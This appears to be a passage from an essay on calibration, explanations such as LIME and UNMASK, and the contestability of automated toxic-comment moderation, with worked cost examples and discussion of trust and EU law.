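*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises the different problem of what experts should do when they disagree with an opaque system. Computational reliabilism gives an answer only if either the expert or the system is demonstrably more reliable, and such cases are rare and hard to establish in high-stakes work. But some text tasks meet this condition, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, where Lai and Tan's classifier far outperformed people.

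### When to follow a single prediction

When a website has to decide about a single comment, a calibrated confidence score can help, especially if the classifier can *abstain*, which means passing a comment to a person instead of labeling it. Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 comments as toxic or harmless:

| Stated confidence | Comments | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
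| 99% | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |

Suppose also that a human review costs $r$ and is always right, while a wrong label costs $L$. If the classifier's confidence is $p$, following it has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. This is cheaper than a review when

$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

If a wrong label costs eight times as much as a review, the threshold is 87.5%, so the website should follow the classifier at 90% and 99% and review the 200 comments at 60%. If each review costs one unit, the 35 remaining errors cost 280 and the reviews cost 200, for a total of 480. Following every label would cost 920, reviewing every comment would cost 1,000, and following the classifier only at 99% would cost 540. The website can therefore make sensible decisions about single comments without any explanation of the labels.

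The scheme can fail even if the calibration is perfect. Suppose 50 of the 300 comments classified with 90% confidence mention a religion, and the classifier is right on only 25 of them. It is right on 245 of the other 250, so it is right on 270 of the 300, which is 90%. But its accuracy on the comments that mention a religion is only 50%, and the website should have reviewed them.

This example also illustrates the generality problem for reliabilism. The classifier is right on 88.5% of all comments, 90% of those it labels with 90% confidence, and 50% of those in that second group that mention a religion. The same comment belongs to all three groups, so it is unclear which figure determines whether believing its label is justified. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliability relative to a task, but someone still has to decide how narrowly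 to define the task.

Calibration can also fail when the texts change. Suppose the website buys a religious forum, where half of the comments at 90% confidence mention a religion. If the classifier's accuracy on each type of comment stays the same, it will be right on only 222 out of 300, or 74%, but its confidence scores will still be 90%. The 78 errors will cost 624, more than twice as much as reviewing all 300 comments. Measuring calibration separately for comments that mention a religion would reveal the problem, but as with the actors' names, someone has to think of checking.

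### How an explanation can suggest what to check

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to give people such ideas. LIME makes copies of a text with random words removed, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple model $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ on these copies. It chooses the $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$. The function $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original text $x$. The second term measures the complexity of $g$, and for text it limits the number of words in the explanation.

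"Slow but truly great" has 16 possible copies. If they all count equally, the best linear approximation of the toy classifier's probability gives "great" a weight of about +0.40, "truly" +0.09, "but" 0 and "slow" −0.18. Unlike a rationale, this explanation includes the evidence against the label.

LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". Removing the message headers didn't completely solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

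Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers explanations for the original classifier and for the version trained on cleaned data. The workers had basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw up to six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The trial tested several methods of choosing the words and messages, with 100 workers for each. The workers were good at picking the cleaned version with every method, although it had the lower held-out accuracy. They did best when LIME chose the words and a second program chose messages that together covered the most important ones.

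In another trial, workers improved the original classifier by marking words for it to ignore. Ten people each saw ten messages, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, producing ten classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and repeating this step once more produced 250 classifiers. Each round took a participant an average of 3.6 minutes. The final classifiers did much better on web pages about religion, which the workers had never seen.

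In the last trial, which used pictures, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the prediction, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

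These trials show that explanations can help people notice faults that held-out accuracy misses. But the researchers chose classifiers whose faults were easy to recognise once highlighted. The wolf trial also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures for longer without explanations. And none of the students saw explanations from a good classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one too.

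The trials don't refute Shen's argument either, because LIME only needs to run the classifier on altered texts, which requires level 2 access. An ordinary accuracy test also revealed the newsgroup problem once the researchers had collected 819 web pages on each subject. The explanations were valuable because they let people find the problem without those pages. Looking at the classifier's outputs might not have been enough, since Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people saw many mistakes by a classifier trained on these messages and still didn't notice what was wrong with the data.

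### Finding shortcuts by experiment

Programs can now also suggest what to check. In UNMASK, a method by Ravuru and Srivastava, a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that a classifier might wrongly use. It writes each pattern as a line of code, such as a check for "never" or "no" in the second of two sentences. UNMASK then runs this code on 5,000 training examples and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

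It then tests whether the classifier uses the pattern. It first checks whether, on texts where the pattern points to the wrong label, the classifier chooses that label unusually often. If so, a language model rewrites texts without the pattern to see whether the classifier's probability changes, and a second language model checks the edits. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

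For sentence pairs, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and the statistical tests reduced these to ten. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. One was a large word overlap between the two sentences, which made the classifiers more likely to predict that one followed from the other. The pattern that neither used had only 27 edited pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect.

For toxic comments, both classifiers used all ten final patterns. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 percentage points, and removing the names of ethnic, racial or religious groups lowered it by 52. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so these figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT's last layer on data in which the patterns were no longer associated with a label. Accuracy in the worst group rose by almost 13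 points, to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, to 91.0%.

This is good evidence for Shen's view, since the method found serious faults by running the classifiers, without examining their internal workings. But it can only find patterns that someone can write as a simple check, so it misses shortcuts based on style or topic. It also missed the effects of mentioning men and women, two of the eight groups in the data.

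Someone also has to decide what counts as a shortcut. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. But an insult is normally a good reason to call a comment toxic, and removing it seems bound to make the comment less toxic.

The results are explanations of a sort. A developer who learns that mentions of religion push comments towards "toxic" knows something about why the classifier makes its predictions, without having needed a rationale for each comment.

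### Trusting the person who uses the model

Ferrario and Loi (2022) take a middle position in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They treat trust as reliance with little or no checking, so they argue that explainability fosters trust only if it gives someone a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads them to check it less.

Skeptics doubt that explanations let users check a system less. A doctor who studies an explanation for every diagnosis is checking the system more. Explanations can help developers fix a model before anyone uses it, but then the evidence for trusting it is the improved model's test results.

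They think explanations are more useful when patients have to decide whether to trust the doctor and the AI together. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a possible skin cancer but hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience. An explanation then shows that the AI relied on parts of the image far from the lesion, and the dermatologist rejects its answer. If explanations help doctors catch errors in this way, patients have more reason to trust the result, because a doctor who doesn't fully trust the AI is checking it.

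*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* likewise argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that whether they do is an empirical question. In the trials of text classifiers, highlights rarely helped people notice a model's mistakes, so the fact that a moderator can see highlights is weak evidence that the moderator and classifier make good decisions together.

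Ferrario and Loi suggest that patients may still have to treat explainability as a sign of reliability, because data on how well a particular doctor works with an AI is scarce and unlikely to become public. A website has less reason to rely on explainability in this way, because it can add comments with known labels to a moderator's queue without identifying them and measure how often the moderator and classifier together label them correctly.

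### Reasons owed to the person affected

Suppose a classifier deletes the comment "As a Catholic, I found the sermon dull". The website could show the writer excellent evidence that its classifier is right 99% of the time. That evidence might justify using the classifier, but it wouldn't help the writer dispute the deletion.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between justifying the use of a model and making its decisions contestable. Justification depends on the model's overall record, which experts can check on everyone's behalf. To contest a single past decision, the person affected has to find the error and needs enough information to demand a reversal. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and some legal scholars argue that a right to an explanation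 follows from it. Critics reply that requiring explanations would hold algorithms to a higher standard than existing institutions meet.

For content moderation, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more specific. When a hosting service removes or restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the service's rules, it generally has to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule that applies, why the content violates it, whether the service used automated means, and how to appeal. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so services don't owe most spammers a statement.

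This duty applies however reliable the classifier is, even when the deletion was correct, and it also covers decisions by human moderators. The statement has to explain why the comment breaks a rule, but it doesn't have to describe the network's calculations. A highlighted insult may be most of what the user needs, but a short, sufficient rationale isn't always enough. For example, the word "Catholic" might be sufficient for the classifier's label without breaking any rule.

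Faithfulness matters here because the statement has to give the facts the decision was based on. If the website told the writer that the comment was insulting when the classifier had flagged it because of the word "Catholic", the writer would appeal on the wrong grounds, and the website might never discover the fault.

A website could tell the writer what change would have reversed the decision, for example that the comment would have stayed up without "Catholic". Huang and Grote find such explanations easy to understand but poor at revealing some kinds of error, such as mistakes in the data. They suggest also letting people try a limited number of their own changes. The writer could then replace "Catholic" with "visitor" and see whether the label changed. This would give the writer a small part of the access that Shen considers sufficient for trust. The website would have to keep the number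 of attempts low, since people could also use the tool to find insults that the classifier misses.
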